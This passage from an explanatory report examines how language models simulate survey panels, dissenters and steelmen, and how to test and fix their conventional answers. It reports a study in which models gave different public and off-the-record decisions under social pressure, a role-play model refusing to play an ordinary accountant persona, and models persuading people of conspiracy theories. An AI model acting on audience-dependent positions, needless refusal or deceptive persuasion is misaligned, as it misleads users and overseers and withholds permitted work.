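| MiniMax-M2-Her (role-play) | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 4.49 |

Seven of the eight models had complexity between 4.6 and 7.3, at most about half the human figure. The eighth, MiniMax-M2-Her, was more varied than the human sample but had the lowest coverage, so nearly all of its variety lay in regions that contained no people. Much of that variety was also noise, since when the same MiniMax persona introduced itself three times, the three texts differed in style almost as much as texts by different personas.

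Xiao and colleagues found that adding more personas did little to broaden a panel. They tried every size from 50 to 1,100, and the larger panels gained little coverage or complexity and became more clustered, whereas a human sample soon fills its range as it grows. Every persona runs on the same network, which gives the same kind of answer to descriptions it treats as alike, so new descriptions mostly produce answers that fall into the existing clusters. Extra training for role-play reduced coverage, from 0.47 to 0.16 for Llama-3.1-8B and, over two successive stages, from 0.64 to 0.56 and then to 0.38 for Qwen3-32B.

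### Counting the answers a panel really uses

The last column of the table is easy to calculate for any panel. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the panel that choose each answer, then

effective number of answers = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

The effective number equals 1 when everybody gives the same answer, and 5 when a panel divides equally among five answers. If 80 of the official's 100 simulated residents rate the plan 3 out of 5, ten rate it 2 and ten rate it 4, the squares of the shares are 0.64, 0.01 and 0.01. They add up to 0.66, so the effective number is 1 / 0.66, or about 1.5, even though the panel has 100 members. If a real survey of the town gave shares of 10%, 25%, 30%, 25% and 10%, the squares would add up to 0.235 and the effective number would be about 4.3.

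The formula doesn't account for which answers people choose. If half the residents rate the plan 1 and half rate it 5, the effective number is 2, and it is also 2 if half choose 3 and half choose 4, even though the residents are sharply divided in the first case and nearly agree in the second. A high number doesn't prove realism either, as MiniMax-M2-Her's 4.49 shows. The number is most useful as a warning. CoSER-Llama-8B, at 1.36, gave the middle rating for 84% of its answers on the personality test, and no more elaborate statistic is needed to see that something is wrong.

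One test is not enough to show that a model is suitable, though. On the moral dilemmas, CoSER-Llama-8B used 4.27 effective answers, the most of any model. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage on personality but used only 1.20 effective answers on the dilemmas, and all 1,144 of its personas agreed on 17 of the 131 dilemmas. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it told each persona to judge as an impartial observer, which is close to an instruction to set the persona aside. The dilemmas had no human answers for comparison.

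### Obedient personas and exaggerated ones

Each of the 1,144 descriptions included the persona's level on five personality traits, such as low, neutral or high extraversion. Xiao and colleagues checked whether the answers followed these labels. They call this fidelity, but this report has so far used the word to mean resemblance to an actual person or group. Answers can follow the labels closely and still bear little resemblance to those of real people with the same traits.

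In the five models that followed instructions best, the "high" and "low" personas differed by 7.7 to 13.7 times the standard deviation within each group. Differences between human groups on these traits are usually 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations, and psychologists call a difference of 2 huge. These models seem to keep every extravert above every introvert in the easiest way, by pushing both to the ends of the scale.

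The comparison is too harsh. The usual human figures are for groups such as men and women, who weren't sorted by the trait being tested. If scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds of a human population differ by about 4 on the same measure, and narrower extremes differ by more. Qwen3-32B's 13.7 is still far too large to be plausible, but the figures near 8 could come from models treating "high" as "among the highest". The labels probably also explain some of the clustering, since each trait has only three possible settings.

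In free text, the personas often left out some of their attributes. By a keyword count, 89% of the self-introductions stated the persona's gender and 86% its country, but only 30% stated its age and 23% its social class. A panel of these personas would look diverse by name and country but say little about money.

All of this evidence comes from post-trained models, mostly open-weight ones with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and none comes from GPT, Claude or Gemini. Park and colleagues' revision partly fills this gap. With demographic prompts, the standard deviation of Claude Opus 5.5's answers was only 70% of that of the participants' answers. With the interview and survey answers together, it rose to 87%. The older GPT-4o had shown little of this narrowing, so the problem has not steadily declined as models have improved.

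### Flattening, caricature and misportrayal

A panel can go wrong in three ways that call for different remedies. In flattening, everyone is too alike. In caricature, the groups are too different from each other. In misportrayal, the members of a group speak as outsiders imagine them. Invented figures for the high street show how the errors would look:

| Panel | Shopkeepers in favour | Other residents in favour | Main reason shopkeepers give against |
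|---|---|---|---|
| Real town | 40% | 60% | Suppliers deliver at midday |
| Flattened | 90% | 90% | Hardly any objections |
| Caricatured | 2% | 98% | Suppliers deliver at midday |
| Misportrayed | 40% | 60% | They dislike change |

The misportrayed panel gets every percentage right, so comparing it with a poll would not reveal the misportrayal. But the official relying on it would go into the meeting with a speech about embracing the future, when the shopkeepers wanted to hear about loading bays.

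In 2023, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang proposed a way to measure caricature in simulations. In 2025, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argued that models that replace human participants can both misportray and flatten identity groups. Lutz and colleagues suspect that group labels lead models to draw on text about a group. If so, misportrayal would follow, because outsiders write much of that text and members seldom mention their group before giving an opinion.

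Flattening and caricature often occur together, because a panel can be uniform within each group and polarised between groups. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, Pew Research Center, September 2026) reports that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and also made some answers look nearly universal. They estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults.

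Park and colleagues' figures show the same pattern. Demographic prompts narrowed the spread of answers and also made opinions follow ideology too closely. On questions related to politics, the average correlation between a participant's answer and their ideology was 0.26, but it was 0.57 in the simulations based on demographic prompts and 0.38 in those based on richer material. Like Holt, real people hold opinions that don't all fit one ideology, and a panel built from demographic labels underrepresents that mix.

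The dominant label need not be political. In a test on the European Social Survey, *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) found that a respondent's country worked like an assumption that further details about the person did not revise. Ten simulated Norwegians may therefore all give the same country-level answer.

A model can also refuse to play people who don't fit its stereotype of a group. In Xiao and colleagues' test, one role-play model declined to play an accountant, partly on the grounds that the persona's combination of high neuroticism and low agreeableness didn't suit a stable accounting career. The researchers had deliberately kept that persona because such accountants exist.

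### Two tests with opinionated roles

People who ask for other perspectives usually want characters who disagree about something, which isn't quite what personality tests and general surveys measure. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) used 17 statements from a German survey of environmental attitudes, which 2,552 people had answered in 2024. Seven of the statements measure emotional reactions (affect), such as worry about the conditions future generations will inherit, and ten measure judgements (cognition), such as whether economic growth has natural limits.

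With no role, 19 of 31 models scored above the average German on both, so a panel on this subject starts with a pro-environmental leaning. The researchers then gave three models 11 identities. Six were stakeholders, including a chief financial officer and an employee of an environmental charity. The other five were attitude types from the survey, ranging from committed environmentalists to two kinds of opponent.

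The stakeholders' scores mostly moved in the expected direction, higher for the charity employee and lower for an economic liberal. The finance chief's scores stayed fairly close to those given without a role. The opponents represented groups that, in the real survey, partly deny climate change or reject environmental policy. When models played them, scores for affect (how much the persona cares about the environment) were reliably lower, but scores for cognition (what it thinks about the environment) were not. An environmentalist might imagine an opponent this way, and a user who wanted the opponent's reasoning would not get much of it.

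Kunkel and colleagues also compared the answers with the real positions of the five types and found that they were off by about 2 points on average, on scales from 0 to 10. According to their description of the method, the user in these prompts claimed to belong to the group, so the figures measure how well a model adapts to its user rather than how well it plays a role.

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, had fifteen models play 100 personas and rate 30 items from a standard questionnaire on moral values, on a scale from 0 to 5. Each persona answered each item ten times, which let the researchers separate how much an answer changes when the same persona repeats it from how much it changes between personas.

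Changing the persona clearly affected the ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.66 to 1.04 points depending on the model. The models differed far more in how much their ratings varied when the same persona was asked repeatedly. The typical standard deviation was about 0.3 points for the least stable models and below 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had set the randomness of the output very low, so ordinary chats will vary more. Even so, asking one persona ten times is a poor way to find ten perspectives, and some models will give the same perspective each time.

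We can't tell from these results whether a spread of 0.66 to 1.04 is too narrow, because Costa and colleagues made no comparison with people. If a panel's answers change a lot when the personas change, they may reflect real disagreement or a caricature of it. Persona effects also transfer poorly between models and wordings, so it isn't safe to assume that a good result on one set of questions will hold for another.

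### What a panel can and cannot stand in for

Percentages are the least trustworthy result of a panel, though they are the most tempting to use. In a real survey of 1,000 people chosen at random, chance alone produces a margin of error of about 3 points, and a larger sample shrinks it. A thousand personas on one model share that model's mistakes, and adding more personas won't average them out. Morris, Leff and Enns found in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that simulated respondents came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their employer sells surveys of real people and has an interest in the result, but the pattern is plausible, because a model is trained on a great deal of text about the president's approval ratings and none about a parking charge in one English town.

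Someone who needs a number may do better to ask the model for an estimate directly. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026), Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 received the national result for a survey question and had to predict how a particular group had answered. They correctly predicted whether the group was above or below the national figure 79% to 83% of the time, against 77% for a simple statistical model that used the group's past answers. Imam sells a rival system, which scored 84%, and so had no motive to flatter Claude. The paper did not compare direct estimates with a role-played panel on the same questions. But a direct estimate at least starts from a real figure, and without a hundred fictional respondents behind it, it is less likely to be mistaken for a measurement.

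Simulated experiments need similar caution. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on their simulated participants. When the simulations had the interviews and survey answers, they distinguished large effects from small ones well, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effect sizes. But the typical effect was 4.9 times too large, and with demographics alone it was 8.2 times too large. The number of participants a study needs depends on the inverse square of the effect size, so a researcher who relied on an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit about a twenty-fourth of the people required. In one of the five experiments, the demographic simulations showed a significant effect where the real participants showed none.

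Panels are more useful for exploration than for measurement. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, includes testing a questionnaire before it goes out among the uses of simulated respondents. Even an unrealistic simulated respondent can run into a question that makes no sense after the previous answer. Researchers at Prolific, a company that recruits human participants, compared simulations with 996 Americans. They recommend simulation for exploratory work but not for measurement, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*.

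Listing considerations is exploratory work of this kind. The official could ask the model what a wheelchair user, a delivery driver, a market trader, a night-shift nurse and the parent of a toddler would want to know about the plan. These circumstances are probably a better basis for a panel than ages and political labels, because each gives the model something practical to reason from. For example, the driver needs somewhere to stop, and the nurse comes home after the last bus. A concern is worth checking whether one persona raises it or sixty do, so the official should merge duplicates and ignore the count.

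The list will still have gaps, even when new personas stop adding to it, because that may only mean that the model can't produce anything more. A few conversations with real residents are the best way to find what is missing. If the official also wants to test later versions of the plan on simulated residents, the simulations are best based on notes from those conversations. Half an hour with each person should be enough to improve them.

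## When the role gives the conventional answer: causes, tests and remedies

A character can have a distinctive voice and still give the answer the model would have given without a role. Suppose a user asks a model to answer as a scientist who wants journals to stop sending papers to reviewers before publication. The character opens with scorn for "the priesthood of reviewers" and complains that review is slow. Then it admits that review filters out the worst papers and concludes that journals should reform the system, not end it. Apart from the tone, this is the model's default answer, with the same claims, caveats and conclusion.

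People complained that language models gave conventional answers before they blamed the roles. In June 2024 the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted on a programming blog (Willison, 2024), wrote that on anything slightly unorthodox "LLMs always just rehash the commonly accepted beliefs". Howard found this worse than unhelpful, because it "gives the mistaken impression that there's nothing to explore". An obvious next step is to ask the model to play a dissenter. If the dissenter also gives the conventional answer, the user is worse off than Howard was, because it seems that even a critic accepts the common view.

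Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured something close to this gap between voice and content. They asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, 50 times each, with and without the role of a poet known for startling imagery. They turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. With the poet role, the responses varied along roughly three times as many dimensions. But when another model labelled the core idea of each response, the labels showed that the role had raised the effective number of ideas only from 3.34 to 3.99, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

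The role did have some effect on content. The most common idea made up about 35% of the responses that the labelling model could classify, down from 48%. The labelling model also failed to classify far more responses in this condition, so it may have missed some new ideas.

### When a conventional answer is the right one

A model that plays a health minister and defends the ministry's policy is playing the role correctly. A conventional answer is a failure only if the person or group being simulated would have said something else. The test is to compare the answer with their own record.

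The conventional answer can also be all that the user needs. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, repeatedly asked models to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. In ten attempts the models gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians have published at least 200. Euclid's proof is enough for somebody who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but not for a student who wants to learn different methods of proof. Kirsten and colleagues accept that a standard answer is often useful, but object to it when the user has asked for alternatives or is exploring, and when millions of users receive the same few examples.

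A model that faithfully plays a dissenter on a settled question will give a wrong answer. If it gives the correct mainstream view instead, the user does not get the dissent they asked for. Faithfulness to a role is therefore different from accuracy, and the remedies below improve only faithfulness.

### More text about dissenters than by them

Outsiders write much of the text that names a group, as the previous section noted. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested whether this affects role-play. They collected answers from 3,200 participants, both members of 16 demographic groups and outsiders imitating those members. They then had four models answer as members of the same groups and compared the texts using six measures of similarity.

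On questions about life as a member of the group, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons when they played people with impaired vision, and in 16 of 24 when they played non-binary people. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration while playing someone with impaired vision, it explained that it could not fully see pictures of crowds at the border. A sighted person might well imagine a blind person answering this way, but a blind person with opinions about immigration would probably just state them.

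The models date from 2023, and the effect disappeared on more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive. Wang and colleagues also studied identities, so applying the result to dissenters is an inference, though it seems a reasonable one. A doctor who rejects a guideline writes about trials and side effects. The phrase "maverick doctor" comes mostly from other people, so a prompt containing it will tend to produce text like theirs. The character then talks at length about being a maverick, mentions courage and the establishment, and gives few of the reasons that such doctors give each other.

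### The Assistant showing through

Several results in earlier sections suggest that the default persona keeps some influence over a character's conclusions. For example, Llama gave up most of Darwin's mistaken beliefs at the first challenge, and roles near the default end of the Assistant Axis changed little when models took them on.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in how models simulate opinions. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three topics, showed them comments from the discussion site Reddit, and asked for their views again. Six models then simulated each participant from demographic details and personality traits. None of the models reproduced the participants' initial views, and none produced realistic changes of mind when it started from a view it had made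 up. The personas had no consistent effect on accuracy. The thin descriptions of participants may be enough to explain these failures, without any influence from the Assistant.

The Assistant's influence is easiest to spot in anything a partisan would leave out of an answer. For example, a scientist who wants to abolish peer review has no reason to add that "both sides raise valid points" or to finish with a list of moderate reforms.

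### Preference training that favours typical answers

Much of post-training relies on people comparing two answers and choosing the better one. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these people tend to prefer familiar text, and that training passes this preference on to the model. The paper examines 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which human raters had scored both answers as equally correct. The raters still tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability.

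Zhang and colleagues write the reward that training maximises as

reward = true usefulness + α × log(probability under the base model)

where α is the strength of the bias. They estimate it at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Standard preference training also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, with a strength β. Solving for the best trade-off gives

trained probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × exp(true usefulness / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

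If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, and only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. Because γ is greater than 1, the most likely answer becomes likelier. For example, suppose a base model gives three equally useful answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and γ is 3. Cubing and rescaling these gives 0.885, 0.111 and 0.004, so the third answer falls from one response in ten to about one in 250.

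The formula concerns what is typical given the prompt, so for a dissenter role it predicts the best-known version of the dissenter. It predicts that the model will give the official line only where most text that follows such a description is already conventional. This cause therefore probably does the most damage when there is also little text by dissenters.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the loss of variety at each stage of training by having 70-billion-parameter Tulu models continue poems. On a scale where 100% is the greatest possible variety, the base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after the model learned from examples to follow instructions, and to 10.8% after preference training. The first stage caused the larger drop and involves no preference comparisons, so typicality bias can't be the whole explanation.

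Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, made the best-known case that the result is uniformity, both within a model and between models. They collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to a request was above 0.8, on a scale where responses to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. They also found that the automatic scorers developers use in training agreed less well with human ratings on answers of similar quality, and on answers that divided the human raters. Those are the cases in which a model would need to learn that several answers are acceptable.

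Schaeffer and colleagues object that responses to unrelated requests are a very weak comparison, since any two answers to the same question share a topic and a format. When they compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Among all pairs of answers to the same request, 61% did, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, so some real uniformity remains. Nobody has yet compared it with the uniformity of human answers. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample, about 80% of the responses to "Write a metaphor about time" compared time to a river, but people have made that comparison since Heraclitus. The researchers tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected most came from chatbots.

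Two further results suggest that this cause is not universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are too varied on some datasets. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) examined 70 million claims from 27 models and found that the variety of claims mostly rose between late 2022 and 2025. Howard's complaint may be less true now than it was in 2024, though every model in that study still offered less variety than the first 40 web pages from a Google search.

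### Training against harmful or deceitful speech

Post-training also teaches models to be honest and considerate, which could make it hard to play somebody who is neither. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested this on 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. The levels were moral paragons such as Jean Valjean, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. Each model received a character profile and a scene and played the character from there. A judge model then listed every inconsistency with the character's traits and gave it between 1 and 5 penalty points. The fidelity score was

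S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

where D is the total of the penalty points, M is the largest single penalty and T is the number of turns the character spoke, which offsets the greater risk of error in a longer performance.

| Moral level | Average fidelity |
|---|---|
| Paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

The largest drop, 0.43, comes between the flawed-but-good characters and the egoists, with a further drop of only 0.09 for outright malicious characters. Evidently the models mainly have difficulty playing people who put their own interests first. Letting the models reason before they answered did not help.

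How the models failed is more informative than the averages. In one scene, a scheming fairy queen tries to talk her way into a rival king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 had the two trade insults and physical threats, and the queen gave away valuable information without getting anything in return. GLM-4.6, the best of the models at playing villains, wrote a guarded exchange in which each probed the other for weaknesses. Someone who asks a model to play a ruthless competitor may likewise get a character who is rude enough to seem convincing but has no plan.

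Yi and colleagues blame safety training, and point out that models with a reputation for it, such as Claude, ranked much lower on villains than on general conversation. That is plausible but not proven, because they did not compare any model with a version that lacked the safety training, and plotting may be harder to write than kindness. The lowest score on villains went to Qwen3-Max. The penalties for individual traits also only partly fit the explanation, since models lost more points on average with loyal paragons (3.43) than with cruel villains (3.33).

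### A role that is itself institutional

Users sometimes request the official line without noticing. A "chief medical officer" or a "senior partner" has a position to protect, so a model that plays the part well will give answers that protect it.

Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, measured the effect of such pressures. Two copies of the same model played colleagues who had to decide whether to promote someone, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. At every turn, each gave a public answer and an off-the-record answer that the other would never see. The prompts contained no instruction to agree or persuade.

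When the scenario specified only the roles, the character under study made different decisions in public and off the record 2.8% of the time. This rose to 39.9% when the scenario included a fact that meant the character stood to gain by agreeing with the colleague or lose by disagreeing, such as a debt to a sponsor or a future grant. Facts that strengthened the character's own position had no such effect, so the extra detail itself did not cause the rise. In one promotion case, the character said off the record that it had gone along with the committee partly to "honor my sponsor's influence", and that the evidence for promotion was still insufficient.

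The ten models tested differed widely. Under pressure, Gemini 3.1 Pro's public and private decisions differed more than 90% of the time, compared with 9.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues warn against treating the off-the-record answer as what the model believes. It is the same character speaking to a different audience. The low figure matters as much as the high one to someone writing a role prompt. Adding "speak off the record" to an ordinary role will probably change very little, because the character had no reason to hold back.

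### Testing whether the role changed the content

A user can check for the failure in about half an hour:

1. Ask the question without a role, twice, in separate conversations.
2. Ask it with the role, at about the same length.
3. Split each answer into single claims, including caveats and recommendations, and count how many of the role's claims also appear in the first default answer.
4. Ask again with an opposed role.
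5. Do the same count for a text by someone who really holds the view.
6. Challenge the character with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

For the third step, Wright and colleagues used the workable rule that two claims are the same if each implies the other. "Review takes months" and "review is slow" match, but "review is slow" and "journals should abolish review because it is slow" do not. A model can split and match the claims, but it will miss some matches, so the claims it leaves unmatched are worth reading.

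The count might look like this for the scientist who wants journals to stop reviewing papers before publication. The answers and the dissenter's essay are invented.

| Claim in the role's answer | In the default answer? | In the dissenter's essay? |
|---|---|---|
| Review takes months | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewers are unpaid and overworked | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewers miss errors and fraud | Yes | Yes |
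| Reviewers favour famous authors | Yes | Yes |
| Review filters out the worst papers | Yes | No |
| Without review, the public would be misled | Yes | No |
| Journals should publish reviewers' reports | Yes | No |
| Journals should train their reviewers | Yes | No |
| Journals should reform review, not end it | Yes | No |
| Publishers profit from free labour | No | No |
| Reviewers can block a rival's work | No | Yes |
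| Reviewers reject bold ideas | No | No |

Nine of the role's 12 claims also appear in the default answer. The dissenter's essay also contains 12 claims, but only the first four in the table appear in the default answer. The other eight include the claims that rejected papers get published elsewhere anyway, that the label "peer-reviewed" makes readers careless, and that reviewers' time would be better spent checking data.

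Neither 9 nor 4 means much alone. Real dissenters agree with the mainstream about a good deal, so an overlap of zero would be suspicious, and two default answers never match perfectly. If a second default answer shares 10 of its 12 claims with the first, the range runs from 10 for no role to 4 for a real dissenter. The role's overlap of 9 is then (10 − 9) / (10 − 4), or one sixth, of the way from the default to the dissenter.

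The content of the shared claims is more revealing than their number. The four that appear in all three texts are complaints that almost any scientist would accept. The role's defence of review, its proposals and its conclusion all come from the default answer, and none of them appear in the dissenter's essay. The counts are also small. If the claims were independent, a gap as wide as 9 against 4 would occur by chance about one time in ten, so it is worth running the role two or three times before concluding that the role is at fault.

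Having the model play the opposite role helps to identify the cause. Suppose a critic of peer review ends by recommending published reports and better training. If a journal editor who defends peer review ends the same way, the Assistant is probably writing both conclusions. If the editor defends it firmly and only the critic is vague, the model may know the mainstream case well and the dissenting one poorly.

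The challenge in the last step needs the most care. A real dissenter has often heard that experts disagree with them and has an answer ready, so a character who at once apologises and endorses reform has not taken on the view. But models also react to doubt when they aren't playing a character. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, had users express scepticism about climate change, vaccines and evolution to three small open-weight models. On climate, Llama 3.1 used nearly three times as much language asserting the consensus when the user was strongly sceptical. Qwen2.5 mostly softened its tone and kept its position, and Mistral hardly reacted. The pattern changed with the subject and over a longer conversation. It is therefore best to put the same challenge to the default answer and compare the claims in the two reactions, ignoring their tone.

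### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Likely cause | What the answer looks like | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Little text by dissenters | The character talks about being a dissenter and gives few reasons | Paste in the dissenters' own writing |
| The Assistant showing through | Balanced caveats, and an opposed role reaches the same conclusion | State the premises and drop the identity |
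| Preference for typical answers | Every new attempt makes the same few points | Ask for several answers with probabilities, or use a base model |
| Training against harmful speech | Insults and threats, but no scheme | Try another model |
| An institutional role | The character defends its office | Choose someone with no office to defend |

Putting **the dissenters' own writing** into the prompt is the best-supported remedy. Park and colleagues' simulations matched people's survey answers much better with interviews than with demographic labels (see the previous section). Wright and colleagues found that adding web pages to the prompt significantly increased the variety of claims in the answers. The increase was larger for the United States, where the pages themselves were more varied. So the choice of texts matters, and a page of summaries by the dissenters' critics will make the problem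 worse. If there is no text to paste, a name may work slightly better than a label. Wang and colleagues found that names such as Darnell Pierre often brought answers closer to those of group members than the label "Black man" did, though a gap remained.

**Stated premises** put the dissent into the prompt, so the model doesn't have to infer it from an identity. Instead of "you are a dissident scientist", the user can write, "Assume that rejected papers are published elsewhere anyway, and that the label makes readers careless. What should journals do?" This is consistent with Pohl and colleagues' conclusion that simulations of changing opinions are unreliable unless they start from realistic opinions. The user still has to check each step, because a model can accept a premise and then reason as if it were false, as Llama usually did with Darwin's.

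Zhang and colleagues propose asking for **several answers with probabilities**, a method they call verbalized sampling. The user asks for five possible answers, each with its probability, and can require every probability to be below 10%. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a direct request, and larger models gained more. On the poem task, the Tulu model kept about two thirds of its base model's variety with this method, but less than a quarter with a direct request. In a role-play where a stranger asked for a charitable donation, the method brought the amounts models gave closer to those of real participants, and the characters more often resisted or changed their minds.

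The probabilities may not be necessary. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the variety of pairs of jokes at an average of 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for a plain request for five jokes, and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with simply asking for all the answers to questions that have many. With 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers and verbalized sampling covered 87.2%. Kirsten and colleagues found that stronger requests recovered only some of the missing answers. A user can start with "give me five different answers" and add the probabilities if the five are too alike.

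The probabilities are also easy to misread. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name American states, the stated probabilities came close to how often each name appears in a large collection of web text. A low probability therefore suggests that few people write the answer, but the answer may still be true.

**A base model** avoids the causes that arise in post-training. Its prompt should be a text to continue, such as the title and first paragraph of an essay by the dissenter. The Tulu figures suggest how much variety is available, but they come from poems, and nobody in these studies measured whether a base model argues a minority view more faithfully. Companies rarely release the base versions of their strongest models, so the user will usually have to accept a weaker one.

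**Switching to another model** can help when a character is too nice. In the villain study, scores for villains ranged from 2.33 for Qwen3-Max to 2.96 for GLM-4.6, while changing the prompt from "you are" to "you are playing" made almost no difference. For ordinary questions, though, the similarities Jiang and colleagues found between models suggest that a second model will often repeat the first one's answer.

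**A less institutional role** removes the reason to conform. A retired hospital doctor can say things about a screening programme that its director can't. If the user needs the director persona, the prompt can specify who is listening and what the director stands to lose, then ask for the same decision without those pressures. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues' results suggest that comparing the two answers will be informative with some models and barely informative with others.

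**Asking a human** is the only remedy when the dissenters have written nothing. It may also be the quickest, since a scientist who has stopped reviewing papers could reply to an email with the seven claims missing from the role-played answer.

### Less conventional and less accurate

All these remedies can produce an answer that is unusual because it is wrong. Suppose the conventional answer is right 90% of the time on some class of questions. An answer that contradicts it can then be right at most 10% of the time, unless the model contradicts the conventional answer more often when that answer is wrong. If a role gives the conventional answer 80% of the time, it is right in at most 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases. A remedy that cuts the conventional answers to 40% makes the role dissent more often but lowers that ceiling to 42%.

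Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling did not reduce accuracy, and that nearly all the answers to questions such as "Name a US state" remained correct. Those questions have many right answers, so the answers can vary and still be correct. But when a question has only one right answer, at least four of any five conflicting answers must be wrong.

Wrong answers may also be persuasive. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The models arguing in favour persuaded people effectively. Afterwards, the experimenters told participants where the model had deceived them and had the model correct its false claims. The study confirms that assigning a position can produce dissenting content, and that persuasiveness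 is a poor guide to whether that content is true.

The new claims are best judged one at a time. The dissenter claims that rejected papers are published elsewhere anyway, which somebody could check by following a journal's rejected manuscripts for a few years. The role's complaint that reviewers reject bold ideas is much harder to check until someone specifies which ideas count as bold.

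## Steelmanning a position and checking the result

Suppose somebody who shops every Sunday wants to understand the people who think shops should close that day, and asks a model to steelman their position. The model produces the argument that time off is worth more when people share it. If everybody has a different free day, families and football teams can't meet, and no single worker can fix that by refusing a Sunday shift. The argument is good, but a churchgoer who has campaigned for Sunday closing for thirty years may not recognise it as her own, because she believes God commanded a day of rest.

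A request for a steelman is ambiguous, because some people mean the strongest argument for a conclusion, whoever might make it, and others mean the case that holders of the view would accept as theirs. Someone deciding how to vote on a Sunday trading law needs the strongest argument, while someone negotiating with the campaigners needs the case they would recognise. For example, the argument that the law gives people shared time off would support closing shops on Tuesdays equally well. A negotiator who relied on it might offer a Tuesday closure instead, which a churchgoer would reject.

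### Caplan's test

The best-known test of whether a case is recognisable comes from a 2011 Econlib blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan. Paul Krugman had told an interviewer that liberals can explain what conservatives think, but conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, doubted this and proposed an ideological Turing test to settle it. He would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman would.

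Caplan describes passing the ideological Turing test as stating opposing views "as clearly and persuasively as their proponents". An impostor only has to match the proponents, and one who argued much better than real libertarians might stand out and lose. A text can therefore pass with a movement's ordinary, weak arguments, which is why LessWrong describes the test as similar to steelmanning in motivation but different in how it works.

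Caplan also argued that if somebody can explain a position correctly and still rejects it, the position is less likely to be right. That inference doesn't apply to language models. A model will write a passable case for almost any position and for its opposite on request, so its success isn't evidence against either.

The set-up can easily spoil the test. In an early attempt, the libertarian Ilya Somin wrote a defence of liberal views for blog readers, and more of them thought it failed than succeeded. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) gives two reasons: the readers already knew that Somin was a libertarian, and he used less aggressive rhetoric than they expected. A model's steelman can have the same problems if the judges know its source or if the model writes in the Assistant's mild manner.

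### How well people do

Psychologists tried something similar in 1972, according to another Econlib post. Students who were hawks or doves on the Vietnam War wrote statements for both sides. Each group rejected more of the statements its opponents had written for its side than of those its own members had written.

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, ran a much larger version at the University of Sheffield. They recruited 600 people in Britain, 100 from each side of three disputes: veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each person wrote three reasons someone on their own side might give and three an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people then rated their agreement with the reasons from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written them. Ten raters from each side scored each reason.

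An imitation passed if people on the imitated side agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with their own side's reasons. That average was rounded to a whole point.

| Writers | Side they imitated | That side's rating of its own reasons | Its rating of the imitations | Imitations that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% |
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% |
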